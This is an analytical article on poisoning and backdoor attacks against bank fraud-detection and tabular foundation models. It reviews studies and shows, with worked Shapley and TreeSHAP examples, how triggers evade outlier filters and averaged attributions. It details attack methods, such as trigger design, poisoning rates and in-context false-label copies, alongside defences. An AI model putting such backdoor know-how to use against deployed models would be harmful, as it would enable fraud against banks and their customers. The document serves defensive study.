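In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) gave their attacker much more access. He could read the training data, alter existing records and change their labels. His trigger was a fixed set of changes to both numerical features and categories such as job title, which he could apply to any record. The researchers tested the trigger on four kinds of model, including XGBoost, and on five datasets, one of which contains 284,807 card payments, about 0.2% of them fraudulent.

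With 1% of the card records poisoned, 99.7% to 99.99% of payments with the trigger received the label "fraud". Accuracy on ordinary payments did not fall. The attack also worked on Google's Vertex AI, a commercial service that automatically trains models on data customers upload. With 2% of the records poisoned, it succeeded in 97% to 100% of cases across the five datasets, and the service gave no warning.

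Those card results concern an attacker who wants genuine payments to look fraudulent. The researchers also tested the opposite direction, which a thief would prefer, and reported similar success rates, such as 99.86%. That rate could hardly come from frauds alone, because the dataset has only a few hundred of them and a single failure would lower the rate by at least 0.17 percentage points. The test probably consisted mostly of genuine payments, and a model without any backdoor would also label nearly all of those genuine. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether the trigger gets fraud approved.

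The false-alarm attack has a different weakness. If an attacker relabels 1% of all records as fraud, the share of fraud in the training data rises from about 0.2% to about 1.2%. A bank that counts its fraud cases would notice this sixfold increase before it trained a model.

A much simpler trigger, which sets a few features to randomly chosen values, worked just as well as the new method on the card data. The new method did better mainly on two smaller datasets, about census income and bank marketing. An attacker who could see only 10% of the training data did nearly as well on the card payments.

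Triggers may become less effective over time. In one experiment, the researchers changed the distribution of a quarter of the features, retrained the models and tested the triggers again. For TabNet, a neural network designed for tables, the triggers' success rate dropped to 19% on the census data and 24% on forest cover data. For another network, SAINT, it stayed above 90% on both. Tajalli and colleagues suggest scheduled retraining to weaken triggers. That could help in some cases, but the loop that Paladini and colleagues simulated depends on regular retraining, so a bank would also want to know what is in the new data.

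### Why outlier filters missed the records

A bank could look for poisoned records by searching for unusual ones. Tajalli and colleagues tried two common filters on training data in which 2% of the records were poisoned. Isolation Forest splits the data at random and flags records that end up alone after few splits. DBSCAN groups records that lie close together and flags those outside any group.

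| Data | Filter | Poisoned records flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | Isolation Forest | 0 of 520 | 520 of 25,528 |
| Census income | DBSCAN | 94 of 520 | 14,204 of 25,528 |
| Forest cover | Isolation Forest | 0 of 9,296 | 9,296 of 455,513 |
| Forest cover | DBSCAN | 2,123 of 9,296 | 63,079 of 455,513 |

Isolation Forest did worse than chance. It flagged 2% of all records, and random selection at that rate would have caught about 10 of the 520 poisoned records and 186 of the 9,296. On the census data, DBSCAN flagged 56% of the clean records but only 18% of the poisoned ones. The attack itself probably causes this, because it favours changes that keep a record close to the most common values in the dataset, so altered records can look more typical than real ones.

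Paladini and colleagues got similar results with bank transfers when they used two other outlier detectors to clean the training data. Neither helped consistently. Depending on the model and the attacker's knowledge, the average amount stolen ranged from 32% lower to 46% higher than without a filter. The crafted transactions were not outliers, because they imitated the customer's own habits.

The researchers attribute these swings to the random choice of victims rather than to the filters. If so, the swings also indicate how noisy the whole study is, and a difference of 30% or 40% between two settings may be due to chance. Chance may also explain the few settings in which the active-learning model lost up to 38.7% more money with training on artificial frauds than without it. Reductions of more than 90%, such as those for XGBoost and the random forest, are much too large to explain this way.

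These detectors looked for strange records, so their results do not rule out other kinds of filter. A poisoned record may be ordinary in itself and do harm only through its label or its effect on the model. Tajalli and colleagues also tried several defences that examine the trained model, and most of those failed as well.

### What each attacker had to control

The experiments differ most in how much they grant the attacker.

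| | Paladini and colleagues | Kühlem and colleagues | Tajalli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How records get in | He makes payments from victims' accounts | He adds records to the insurer's data | He alters records already in the data |
| Who sets the label | The bank | The attacker | The attacker |
| Access to training data | None needed, but he has similar data from the same bank | None needed, though it helps to know how the insurer prepares the data | All of it, or at least a tenth |
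| What he needs afterwards | Continued access to the accounts | A customer or claim that matches the pattern | Control over the features in the trigger |

The constraint in the last row especially limits the trigger attacks. Kühlem and colleagues point out that an applicant cannot change her age or city to match a trigger pattern without making a false statement, which could void the contract. An attacker would therefore have to choose who will benefit before planting the trigger, or plant several triggers.

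The obstacle is greater in the card dataset, where 28 of the 30 inputs are mathematical combinations of original fields that the publishers kept confidential. The researchers could change these numbers in a file, but nobody could make a payment that produces them on demand. Banks' aggregated features pose a milder version of the same problem. Paladini and colleagues note that changing such features directly may give values that no real sequence of payments could produce, which is why their attacker worked with amounts and times instead.

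Preparing the data can also stop an attack by accident. If an insurer removes duplicate records, 200 identical claims become one. If it drops a rare feature value before training, a trigger that uses that value disappears too.

### From simulations to real banks

The researchers ran all of these attacks on stored data, not on the working system of a bank or an insurer. Paladini and colleagues come closest to a real bank, but they make two assumptions that help their attacker. The attacker's stand-in model learned from the same bank's customers, and they acknowledge that they did not test data from elsewhere. They also assume that the theft from a victim stops only when the fraud model flags a payment. Over two months, some of the 30 customers would surely have looked at their balance and called the bank. Each call would have ended the theft from that account and, if the bank traced the earlier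 payments, corrected their labels.

A fraudster who moves money between his own accounts would face no such calls. But he would gain nothing from the payments themselves, and the simulation does not cover him because its attacker earns money from every crafted transaction that gets through. The experiments therefore leave open whether an outsider could shift a model with payments that steal nothing and then profit from the change on other accounts.

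Public fraud reports would be a poor guide to how often poisoning happens. A bank hit by the simulated attack would find a few dozen hijacked accounts and a series of growing transfers, and would probably record them as ordinary account takeovers. It would have to retrain its model without those payments and compare the scores to discover that they had also changed the model.

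## What a feature attribution measures

A bank can measure how crafted transactions changed a model by retraining it without them, but only if it already knows which transactions they are. It can compute feature attributions without knowing this. A feature attribution is a number for each input, positive if the input raised the fraud score and negative if it lowered the score.

Feature attributions describe the model, whether or not it is right about fraud. If false labels have trained it to score a certain kind of payment as harmless, an accurate attribution will show that payment's features adding little to the score. The same score can also have several accurate attributions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the methods and argue that all of them depend on assumptions. Most need a rule for estimating what the score would have been without a given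 feature.

### The Shapley value

Features that work together are hard to credit separately. In the four-cell model, a transfer with neither feature scores 0.001, a new payee alone scores 0.02, a high amount alone scores 0.01, and the two together score 0.60. If we start from a transfer with neither feature and make the payee new first, the payee adds 0.019 and the amount then adds 0.58. In the other order, the amount adds 0.009 and the payee adds 0.59.

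Lloyd Shapley published the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to share the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. It averages each feature's contribution over all the orders, which here gives the payee (0.019 + 0.59)/2 = 0.3045 and the amount (0.58 + 0.009)/2 = 0.2945.

For a model with d features, let v(S) be the score when only the features in the set S are known. The Shapley value of feature i is

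φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is what feature i adds once the features in S are known. The first is the share of all d! orders in which exactly those features come before i. With two features each term has a weight of 1/2. With three, the weight is 1/3 when i comes first or last and 1/6 for each of the two cases in between.

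Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the score with all features known minus the score with none known.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set receive the same attribution.
- Null player: a feature that never changes the score receives zero.
- Additivity: if a model is the sum of two others, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions in those two.

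The proof, which Sarpong and Commey outline, writes any v as a sum of simple functions, each of which is nonzero only when every feature in some group is present. For each function, features outside the group get zero by the null player axiom, and features in the group get equal shares by symmetry and efficiency. By additivity, a feature's Shapley value for v is the sum of its shares. So when an effect needs three features at once, the Shapley value tends to spread it over all three, even if an attacker planted only one.

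*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the name SHAP for this use of Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain a score as a starting value plus one number per feature, only Shapley values have three properties they wanted. One of these, consistency, matters to a bank that compares two versions of its model. If a feature adds at least as much to the score in the new version as in the old one, whichever other features are known, its attribution cannot fall. A fall means the feature now adds less for at least one combination of other known features, provided the bank defines v the same way for both versions.

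### The background sample

A fraud model cannot score a transaction with half its inputs blank, so v(S) needs a definition. The usual solution is to take a background sample of K transactions. The known features keep the values of the transaction x that the bank wants to explain, each background transaction b in turn supplies the rest, and v(S) is the average of the resulting scores:

v(S) = (1/K) · Σ f(x for features in S, b for the others)

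With no features known, v is simply the model's average score over the background sample, or base value.

For the "both" transaction, this example uses the clean model's 10,000 training records as background. Of these, 21% have a high amount and 10% have a new payee.

- Nothing known: 0.0105
- New payee known: 0.79 × 0.02 + 0.21 × 0.60 = 0.1418
- High amount known: 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.0690
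- Both known: 0.60

The new payee therefore receives ½ × [(0.1418 − 0.0105) + (0.60 − 0.0690)] = 0.331, and the high amount receives ½ × [(0.0690 − 0.0105) + (0.60 − 0.1418)] = 0.258. These two attributions and the base value of 0.0105 add up to the score of 0.60, allowing for rounding.

Other background samples give different answers for the same transaction and the same model.

| Background sample | Base value | New payee | High amount |
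|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 training records | 0.0105 | 0.331 | 0.258 |
| The 105 frauds | 0.348 | 0.133 | 0.119 |
| The 900 "new payee only" records | 0.020 | 0 | 0.580 |

None of these attributions is a mistake. When this transfer is compared with other transfers to new payees, the whole difference in score is attributed to the amount and none to the new payee. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) treats the background, the data used for comparison, as part of what a Shapley value measures. A random sample of the training data estimates the same quantity as the full data, but a summary made by clustering the data estimates a different one.

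Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection*, tested how the choice of background affects an explanation, using a public dataset of card payments. They explained a payment first against a background of only genuine payments, then against only frauds. The features ranked most important changed more for a random forest, a gradient-boosted model and a neural network than for logistic regression or a single decision tree. They compared only one payment, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement, but the sensitive models include the kinds that banks mostly use. According to *RelShap* (2026), the choice of background matters little as long as it resembles the training data, but a skewed or manipulated background can badly distort the explanation.

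### TreeSHAP

The formula runs over every subset of features, and 30 features have about a billion subsets. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced a much faster method for decision trees, TreeSHAP, which Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) developed further in *Explainable AI for Trees*. It is fast because each path through a tree involves only a few features. It goes down the tree once, records for each subset size what proportion of subsets would end up in each leaf, and weights the leaf values accordingly. Additivity lets it treat each tree separately and add the results.

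For T trees with at most L leaves and depth D, the number of steps grows with T·L·D², compared with T·L·M·2^M for the direct calculation with M features. A model with 1,000 trees of depth 4, 16 leaves per tree and 30 features would need on the order of 256,000 steps instead of 500 trillion.

TreeSHAP has two versions, which define an absent feature differently. The path-dependent version uses no background sample. When it reaches a question about an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training records that went each way. The interventional version uses a background sample, as described above. It compares the transaction with one background transaction at a time and follows both branches only where the two transactions would take different branches. Laberge and Pequignot (2022) formally proved that this works in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*.

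The interventional version needs more computation as the number of background transactions grows. Lundberg and colleagues used 200. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) cites a recommendation of 100 to 1,000 in the software's documentation and describes the interventional version as the software's default.

The choice of version affects any comparison between an old model and a new one. Suppose a single tree represents the clean four-cell model and splits on the payee first. The path-dependent version gives the new payee 0.299 and the high amount 0.290. If the tree splits on the amount first, the values become 0.347 and 0.243, although every transaction still gets the same score. The interventional version gives 0.331 and 0.258 for both trees, because it depends only on the model's inputs and outputs. Retraining can easily rearrange trees, so path-dependent attributions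 could shift even when the model's decisions have not changed.

Attributions also depend on the scale of the model output being explained. Basic TreeSHAP divides F(x), the sum of a gradient-boosted model's leaf values, among the features. F(x) is the log-odds of the score, ln(score/(1 − score)). With a background sample, TreeSHAP can divide the score itself.

### LIME and Integrated Gradients

LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explains a single case with a short linear formula, g. It makes altered copies of the case, scores each copy with the full model, f, and fits g to the scores, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The chosen g minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L is the error of g compared with f, weighted by resemblance π, and Ω penalises long formulas. The coefficients of g are the explanation. In one test, a text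 classifier separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting". Lundberg and Lee proved that the coefficients equal Shapley values under a particular weighting, which is not the one LIME uses. LIME can be faster than SHAP when neither exploits the structure of the model. To explain one payment scored by a gradient-boosted model, Psychoula and colleagues needed about 5 seconds with LIME, and 120 seconds with SHAP and 600 background payments. However, LIME's formula often gave a score far from the model's, which they attribute to the many categorical features in fraud data.

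Integrated Gradients is a method for neural networks, whose scores change smoothly with their inputs. The method, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), follows a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x and adds up how steeply the score responds to each feature along the way: IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα. The attributions add up to the change in score, F(x) − F(x′). A decision tree's score is flat except where it jumps, so the method does not suit the tree models that many banks use. It can also disagree with the Shapley value. For a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients credits the first input with the whole increase, while the Shapley value gives each input half. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan argued that their method was the only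 one to satisfy certain axioms, but others later found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) recounts these and proves four uniqueness results of its own.

### One transaction or an average over many

All these methods explain one score at a time. To summarise a whole model, developers usually average the absolute value of each feature's attribution over many transactions. A signed average would be useless because positive and negative attributions can cancel. They cancel exactly for every feature of the clean four-cell model when it is explained against its own training data.

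A feature's average attribution can be very different from its attribution for a single record. The new payee's attribution is 0.331 for a "both" transfer, but its average size over all 10,000 records is 0.020, because 90% of transfers go to familiar payees and the attribution for those is close to zero. Lundberg and colleagues found the same pattern in a model of mortality risk trained on 14,407 people, where some medical measurements had little importance on average but were decisive for a few individuals. They therefore recommend plotting a dot for every person instead of one bar per feature.

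*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) observes that practitioners typically discard features whose average SHAP value is small. That may be reasonable for an ordinary model, but a backdoor is designed to matter only in rare cases.

### Case A: the score halves but the reasons stay the same

Suppose the 100 crafted transactions from the earlier example have lowered the "both" cell's score to 0.30. The bank explains a "both" transfer again, using the poisoned model's 10,100 training records as the background. About 21.8% of these records have a high amount and 10.9% have a new payee.

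| Known features | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0105 | 0.0104 |
| New payee | 0.1418 | 0.0810 |
| High amount | 0.0690 | 0.0416 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.30 |

For the poisoned model, the new payee's attribution is ½ × [(0.0810 − 0.0104) + (0.30 − 0.0416)] = 0.165. The high amount's attribution is ½ × [(0.0416 − 0.0104) + (0.30 − 0.0810)] = 0.125.

Both attributions have halved, but the new payee's share of the total has risen only from 56% to 57%, so an analyst would see the same two reasons in the same order and nearly the same proportions. The change of background contributes little to this, since the poisoned model's attributions are 0.166 and 0.126 if the bank keeps the clean background.

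The change is even less noticeable on the scale of F(x), which basic TreeSHAP uses. The new payee's attribution falls from 3.81 to 3.09 and the high amount's from 2.70 to 2.13, each by about a fifth. A chart of averages would show the new payee falling from 0.020 to 0.014 and the high amount from 0.018 to 0.013, again in the same order.

A bank that stored the old attributions could notice the drop, but it would learn little more than it could from the scores, because the attributions and the base value must add up to the score. When the score falls by 0.30 and the base value hardly changes, the attributions must fall by about 0.30 in total. The drop would not be evidence of an attack either, because 100 genuine furniture purchases would produce the same model and therefore the same attributions.

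### Case B: a trigger that disappears in the average

Suppose a third feature, such as an unusual value in an optional field, appears in 1% of transactions regardless of payee and amount. The clean model does not use it, so by the null player axiom the feature's attribution is zero for every transaction. The poisoned model differs from the clean one only in scoring a "both" transfer at 0.05 when the unusual value is present. The background is still the clean data.

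For a "both" transfer with the trigger, the calculation compares v with and without the trigger for each set of other known features.

| Other known features | Trigger unknown | Trigger known | Difference | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0104 | 0.0050 | −0.0054 | 1/3 |
| New payee | 0.1406 | 0.0263 | −0.1143 | 1/6 |
| High amount | 0.0685 | 0.0140 | −0.0545 | 1/6 |
| Both | 0.5945 | 0.0500 | −0.5445 | 1/3 |

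For example, when the payee and amount are known but the trigger is not, 99% of the background transactions give a score of 0.60 and 1% give 0.05, so the average score is 0.5945. The weighted sum of the differences is −0.211 for the trigger, +0.147 for the new payee and +0.104 for the high amount.

The explanation is informative here because the largest attribution belongs to a field that should be irrelevant, and that field strongly lowers the score of a transfer that otherwise looks like fraud. But the attribution understates the trigger's effect, which is a 0.55 cut in the score. The trigger works only in combination with the other two features, so part of the reduction is attributed to them. The new payee's attribution falls from 0.331 to 0.147, and the high amount's falls from 0.258 to 0.104.

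Over all traffic, however, the trigger's average attribution is only about 0.00015 in size, compared with about 0.020 for the new payee. Only one transfer in 10,000 has all three features, so the attribution of −0.211 on those transfers adds just 0.00002 to the average. On a chart of average importance, the trigger would come last by a wide margin. A developer who removed the feature from the model for that reason would also happen to remove the backdoor, but leaving the feature off the chart would have no effect on it.

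The bank would also have to explain a "both" transfer that contains the trigger, but that transfer scores 0.05, so the bank accepts it without review. A "both" transfer without the trigger scores 0.60 and goes to an analyst, but the trigger field's attribution is only +0.002. Recording each feature's largest attribution as well as its average would help if the bank explained enough accepted payments. Even in a random sample of 10,000 transfers, there is a 37% chance that none has all three features, and an attacker could raise that chance by choosing a trigger value much rarer than 1%.

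## Transactions inserted into the history a model reads when it scores

Inserting crafted transactions into an account's history can lower a fraud score without retraining the model. Insertion affects only accounts whose history has changed.

Most tree-based models use past transactions only as aggregated features, such as a 30-day average. A sequence model, usually a neural network, processes the transactions one by one. It updates a numerical summary of the account after each transaction and computes the score from that summary.

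### Two payments and a 30-day average

Suppose the four-cell model counts an amount as high when it is more than five times the customer's average payment over the last 30 days. A customer has made ten payments in that time, averaging €120. A transfer of €900 to a new payee is 7.5 times her average, so it falls in the "both" cell, scores 0.60 and goes to an analyst.

Now suppose someone with access to her account first makes two payments of €500. Each is less than five times the average, so the bank accepts both. Her 30-day total rises from €1,200 to €2,200 over 12 payments, and the average becomes €183. The €900 transfer is now 4.9 times the average, so it falls in the "new payee only" cell and scores 0.02, although the model has not changed.

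The effect ends once the two payments are more than 30 days old and drop out of the average. If the customer's habits have not changed, the transfer would then score 0.60 again. A bank could also use the median, which two large payments among twelve would barely move, but a median reacts more slowly when a customer really does start to spend more.

Feature attributions give little warning of inserted transactions. With the clean model's training records as the background, the €900 transfer after the insertion gets +0.074 for the new payee and −0.065 for the amount. An analyst would conclude that the payee is new but the amount is normal for this customer. This describes the model accurately, but the amount looks normal because the two inserted payments changed the customer's average, and the attributions don't show which payments produced that average.

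### Added transactions in customers' histories

Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, tested inserted transactions on sequence models, using customer data from three financial institutions. Each record held the type of merchant, the amount and the time. The models predicted a customer's age group, departure or loan default rather than fraud. The attacker could not see the target model, so he trained a substitute on other customers' data and used it to choose which transactions to add.

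The table gives the most effective of the attacks that only added transactions to the end of the history. The target and substitute models were the same type of network.

| Prediction | Average history | Transactions added | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group, first dataset | 86 | 2 | 55% |
| Age group, second dataset | 43 | 2 | 88% |
| Customer leaving | 48 | 4 | 54% |
| Loan default | 268 | 6 | 56% |

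The percentages in the table depend on how one reads the paper's main measure. Fursov and colleagues describe it as accuracy under attack, but their formula counts unchanged predictions. The table follows the formula because some of the paper's values are well above the model's accuracy on untouched data, which makes sense only under that reading. They also claim that about two changes fool a model at least 80% of the time. For added transactions, only the results on the second age dataset support this claim.

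The results also count changed predictions in both directions, so they pool future defaulters who now look safe, the cases a lender would worry about, with reliable borrowers who now look risky. The attack was much less effective when the attacker's substitute model was a different type of network from the target. On the second age dataset, four added transactions changed 81% of predictions when the network types matched and 20% in a test where they differed. Spending more money made little difference, because the models relied mostly on the type of merchant.

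Two defences worked well. The researchers added about 15,000 manipulated histories with correct labels to the training data, and the model then resisted most of the attacks. They also trained a separate model to recognise manipulated histories. This second model was right 97% to 100% of the time when the attacker had added transactions at the end of the history. One reason is that the strongest of these attacks kept adding purchases from the same few types of merchant, and only 11% of the added purchases were of a type the customer had made before.

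The one attack that the detector did not reliably catch, Sampling Fool, replaces past records with plausible alternatives drawn from a model of ordinary spending. The detector was right only 42% to 66% of the time against it, compared with 50% for guessing. But an outsider cannot rewrite payments that a bank has already recorded, so the threat comes mainly from insiders.

The researchers tested the detector on equal numbers of real and manipulated histories, so its accuracy would look less impressive in a bank. If 100 of a million histories were manipulated and the detector was right 99% of the time on both kinds, it would catch 99 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. The detector had also trained on the same attacks it faced in the test.

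### Which customers are most exposed

Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues (2023), in *FRAUDability*, inserted artificial frauds into the 2010–2012 purchase histories of an online shop's customers and tested whether anomaly detectors would detect them. The detectors had no fraud labels and processed the histories in overlapping windows of ten transactions. Each transaction appeared in up to ten windows, so later purchases could still expose an earlier fraud.

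For randomly chosen customers, 24% of frauds with random values went undetected. This rose to 36% when the attacker predicted the customer's next amount, and to 93% when he optimised the fraud against a substitute detector. With data on 1,921 customers, he could also predict who was poorly protected and target them. Among the 100 most exposed customers, the three rates were 38%, 58% and 99%.

Exposed customers tended to have high average amounts, long gaps between purchases and amounts that varied a lot. Doytshman and colleagues noticed this when they inspected the data, but do not say how strong the pattern is. It is consistent with the fact that one large payment raises an average more when there are fewer other payments. If the customer in the example had made two payments of €120 in 30 days instead of ten, a single payment of €500 would raise her average to €247 rather than €155.

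The study measured whether the inserted fraud itself went unnoticed, but did not test whether it made a later theft easier. It also left out everyone with fewer than 30 purchases, which removed about 99% of the shop's customers. The results therefore don't cover new accounts, where one transaction matters most. A bank could still use the method to decide which customers need an extra login check or a lower alert threshold.

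### Six altered frauds on a working system

Attacks tested on stored data may fail against a system in daily use. Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, sent 44 altered frauds to a production system whose purpose they kept confidential. The system gave 35 of them a lower score than the original and accepted six, or 13.6%, without human review. With so few attempts, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be between about 6% and 27%.

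These researchers, all at Sony, changed the transaction but not its history. Their method treats any field the system computes, such as a customer's past borrowing, as fixed, so their result is about evasion.

On a public dataset of loan applications, the same methods got every targeted application past the model. The attack could query that model at each step, whereas the researchers had to use a substitute for the production system. The two tests also used different data, so access to the model may not explain the whole gap in success rates, but the gap is still a reason to distrust rates near 100%.

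Lunghi and colleagues noted in 2025 that earlier attacks on card fraud detection assume a model that uses only the raw fields and the customer's own history. An attacker with one hijacked account should find it much harder to alter features computed from everyone who pays a given shop or account.

In *πCreds*, Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge people's expertise in a type of product from their Amazon purchases. The system verified that the purchase records were authentic, so a cheat had to spend real money, but a modest budget still shifted the score noticeably. A bank's records have the same weakness, since they show that a payment took place but not why someone made it.

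### Models that read labelled examples

Insertion and poisoning are easy to tell apart when training and scoring are separate steps, but tabular foundation models remove that separation. Developers train these models in advance, mostly on artificial tables. The user then supplies the case to be scored and a set of labelled records, called the context, from which the model infers the answer in a single pass. A false record in the context changes the next score without retraining, as insertion does, but it works through a wrong label, as poisoning does.

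Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested the simplest version of this attack in October and November 2026. He took a case that the model classified correctly, placed an exact copy with the wrong label among at most 2,400 context records, and ran the model on the case again. Across 30 public datasets, one copy reversed an average of 53% of correct predictions by the model TabICL and 65% by TabPFN. Three copies reversed 94% and 97%. Copies with the correct label reversed almost none, so the false label was responsible. Overall performance on other cases hardly changed, so a bank that monitored only that would not have noticed the attack.

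On the card-payment dataset, a single copy reversed 55% of TabICL's correct predictions and 63% of TabPFN's, and three copies reversed all of them. But at most five of the roughly 30 payments tested were frauds, so these figures mostly measure how often the attacker could make genuine payments look fraudulent, which is of little use to a thief.

Models that learn by training were vulnerable too. When Alparslan trained them on the same records, one copy reversed 99% of a random forest's correct predictions, 52% for CatBoost (a form of gradient boosting) and 2% for logistic regression. In the insurance experiments of Kühlem and colleagues, by contrast, a gradient-boosted model often withstood hundreds of crafted records. The settings probably explain much of the difference. Kühlem and colleagues' model required at least 170 records in each leaf, whereas Alparslan kept the default settings,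 under which a random forest can usually give a single record its own leaf.

The timing of this attack is new. If the bank fixes the context once and reuses it, an attacker has to insert his record beforehand, much as with training data. If the model reads a table that staff or systems are still updating, a new record takes effect immediately, and an insider could delete it after the prediction. Alparslan therefore recommends logging the context used for each prediction, as well as restricting who can write to the table.

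The attacker he describes can write labels, which someone outside a bank cannot. However, a bank that labels accepted payments legitimate by default would add the labels for the attacker. With a live table, a theft that passed could immediately serve as a legitimate example for the next similar one, before a customer's complaint could correct the label.

TabPFN's prediction is a weighted vote among the context records, so the weights show how much each record contributed. In 83% of the predictions that one copy of the false record reversed, that record carried the largest weight. It held only 31% of the total on average, too little to decide the vote alone. Genuine records of the wrong class held another 45%, about four times their usual share, which left 23% for the correct label. An analyst who looked up the most heavily weighted records would often have found the false one, along with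 several genuine ones.

A check for exact duplicates of the case being scored found every false record and raised false alarms for 2% of cases. It would miss near-copies, and a thief who repeats a payment can easily change the amount by a few cents.

### Attributions over past events

An attribution can also divide a score among past transactions instead of features. In the example of the 30-day average, the players are the two €500 payments, and the ten other transactions stay in place. Without either payment, the €900 transfer scores 0.60. With only one, the transfer is still 5.8 times the average and scores 0.60. With both, it scores 0.02. The Shapley value assigns each payment half of the change, −0.29, so the attribution identifies the inserted transactions.

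*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020), from the fraud detection software company Feedzai, developed this idea for sequence models. It measures a past event's contribution by replacing events, in many combinations, with an event that has the average value for every feature. The researchers applied it to a model that detects stolen bank accounts from logins, payments and changes to account settings. On average, the latest event accounted for 41% of the score and earlier events for 59%.

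In one case, a payment received a score of 0.84, but the payment itself contributed only 0.001. A change to the account's settings four steps earlier contributed 0.48. A login from a new location and then payments followed that change, a familiar pattern in account theft. An explanation of the latest payment alone would have left out the settings change.

Inserted transactions are harder to detect with explanations. They lower the fraud score, so they would have negative attributions on a payment that the bank accepts. Bento and colleagues explained only sequences that the model had flagged as fraud and did not test the method under attack.

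The median account had about 139 events, far too many to test in every combination, so TimeSHAP groups older events together once their joint contribution is close to zero. An old event that strongly raised the score and an inserted one that lowered it could therefore cancel out and be hidden in the same group. Even with this grouping, results varied between runs by about as much as their average size.

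Spreading an insertion over more payments also weakens the signal. If the attacker had made three payments of €500 when two were enough, each would have received −0.19 instead of −0.29. He may also be able to influence the explanation. For models that classify time series such as sensor readings, *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) describes changes to the input that both alter the prediction and steer the attribution.

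If an analyst finds a past payment with an attribution of −0.29, she can conclude that the later transfer would have looked much riskier without it. She still can't tell whether someone made the payment to lower the score, because a customer who had just bought a fridge and a washing machine would produce the same numbers. To distinguish manipulation from ordinary spending, she would have to find out who received the money, whether that account is linked to the new payee, and whether the customer remembers the payments.

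A bank could get much of the same information more easily by scoring each large transfer twice, once with the full history and once without the last few days. In the example, the score would be 0.02 with the full history and 0.60 without the last few days, and the bank could hold the transfer because of that difference alone. This check would also delay some customers who had just bought a fridge, and it would miss a fraudster who made his two payments three weeks earlier.

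## The argument that attributions reveal poisoned training data

Scoring a transfer with and without the last few days of history protects one account at a time. To find poisoning, the bank has to examine the model itself. Psychoula and colleagues suggested in 2021 that explanations could help detect adversarial behaviour in fraud detection, but they did not test the idea. It depends on four premises:

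1. Poisoning changes how the model uses its features.
2. Attributions report how the model uses its features.
3. The change stands out from the changes that ordinary retraining causes.
4. Someone who sees the change can recognise it as an attack and act on it.

Poisoning does harm only if it changes some scores, and Shapley values depend only on scores. If the bank explains the same transactions every time, changes in what customers buy cannot affect the inputs, so any difference in the explanations must come from the model. Staff also know the features by name, so they would probably ask questions if an optional field suddenly began to lower scores.

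The bank doesn't need to know which records are crafted or have labels for the transactions it explains. It can therefore compute attributions on the day it trains a model, whereas it can't measure accuracy on recent payments until customers have had time to complain.

### Comparing a new model with a reference model

The argument implies a check before each release. The bank sets aside a fixed set of transactions it trusts, such as payments that customers have confirmed, and a fixed background sample. It then takes these steps:

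1. Score the trusted transactions with the new model and with a reference model.
2. Compute the attributions under both models, using the same method and background.
3. For each feature i and transaction j, calculate the difference Δᵢⱼ = φᵢⱼ(new) − φᵢⱼ(reference).
4. For each feature, record the average size and the largest size of Δ.
5. If either exceeds a set limit, hold back the new model and inspect the training records added since the reference.

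The bank could choose the limits by training the reference model several times on random parts of the trusted data and measuring how much the attributions vary.

Comparing scores alone would be simpler and would often find the same thing. Attributions sum to the score minus the base value, so they add information only about how a change is divided among the features. This can still matter, because changes in two attributions may cancel out and leave the score unchanged.

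The four-cell model shows how. Suppose the trusted transaction is a small payment to a new payee, and the background consists of high payments to familiar payees. Crafted records then halve the score of the "both" cell from 0.60 to 0.30. The trusted payment still scores 0.02 and the background payments still score 0.01, so a comparison of scores finds nothing. To compute an attribution, however, the bank also scores mixtures of the two, including a high payment to a new payee. The new payee's attribution is

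- before: ½ × [(0.60 − 0.01) + (0.02 − 0.001)] = 0.3045
- after: ½ × [(0.30 − 0.01) + (0.02 − 0.001)] = 0.1545

The amount's attribution changes from −0.2945 to −0.1445, which cancels this out exactly. The attributions have revealed a change in the scoring of a kind of payment that neither sample contains. This is a substantial advantage of the procedure, because any trusted set will lack some rare combinations. The bank could instead score the mixed transactions with both models, without using attributions, but it would then have to decide which mixtures to try.

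### Which model to use as the reference

Comparing each retrained model with the previous version makes slow poisoning hard to detect. Suppose an insider adds records that lower the "both" cell's score by 0.05 at each of six retrainings, from 0.60 to 0.30. With the clean training records as background, each step lowers the new payee's attribution for a "both" transfer by 0.0275. If the alarm limit is 0.05, a comparison with the previous version never raises an alarm. A comparison with the original model raises one at the second retraining, when the total change reaches 0.055.

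With an old reference model, genuine drift also accumulates and will eventually exceed the limit without any attack. The bank could instead train a separate reference model on records old enough for complaints to have arrived, but that model would not reflect the latest frauds. If the reference model was trained on the same crafted records as the new one, their attributions will match.

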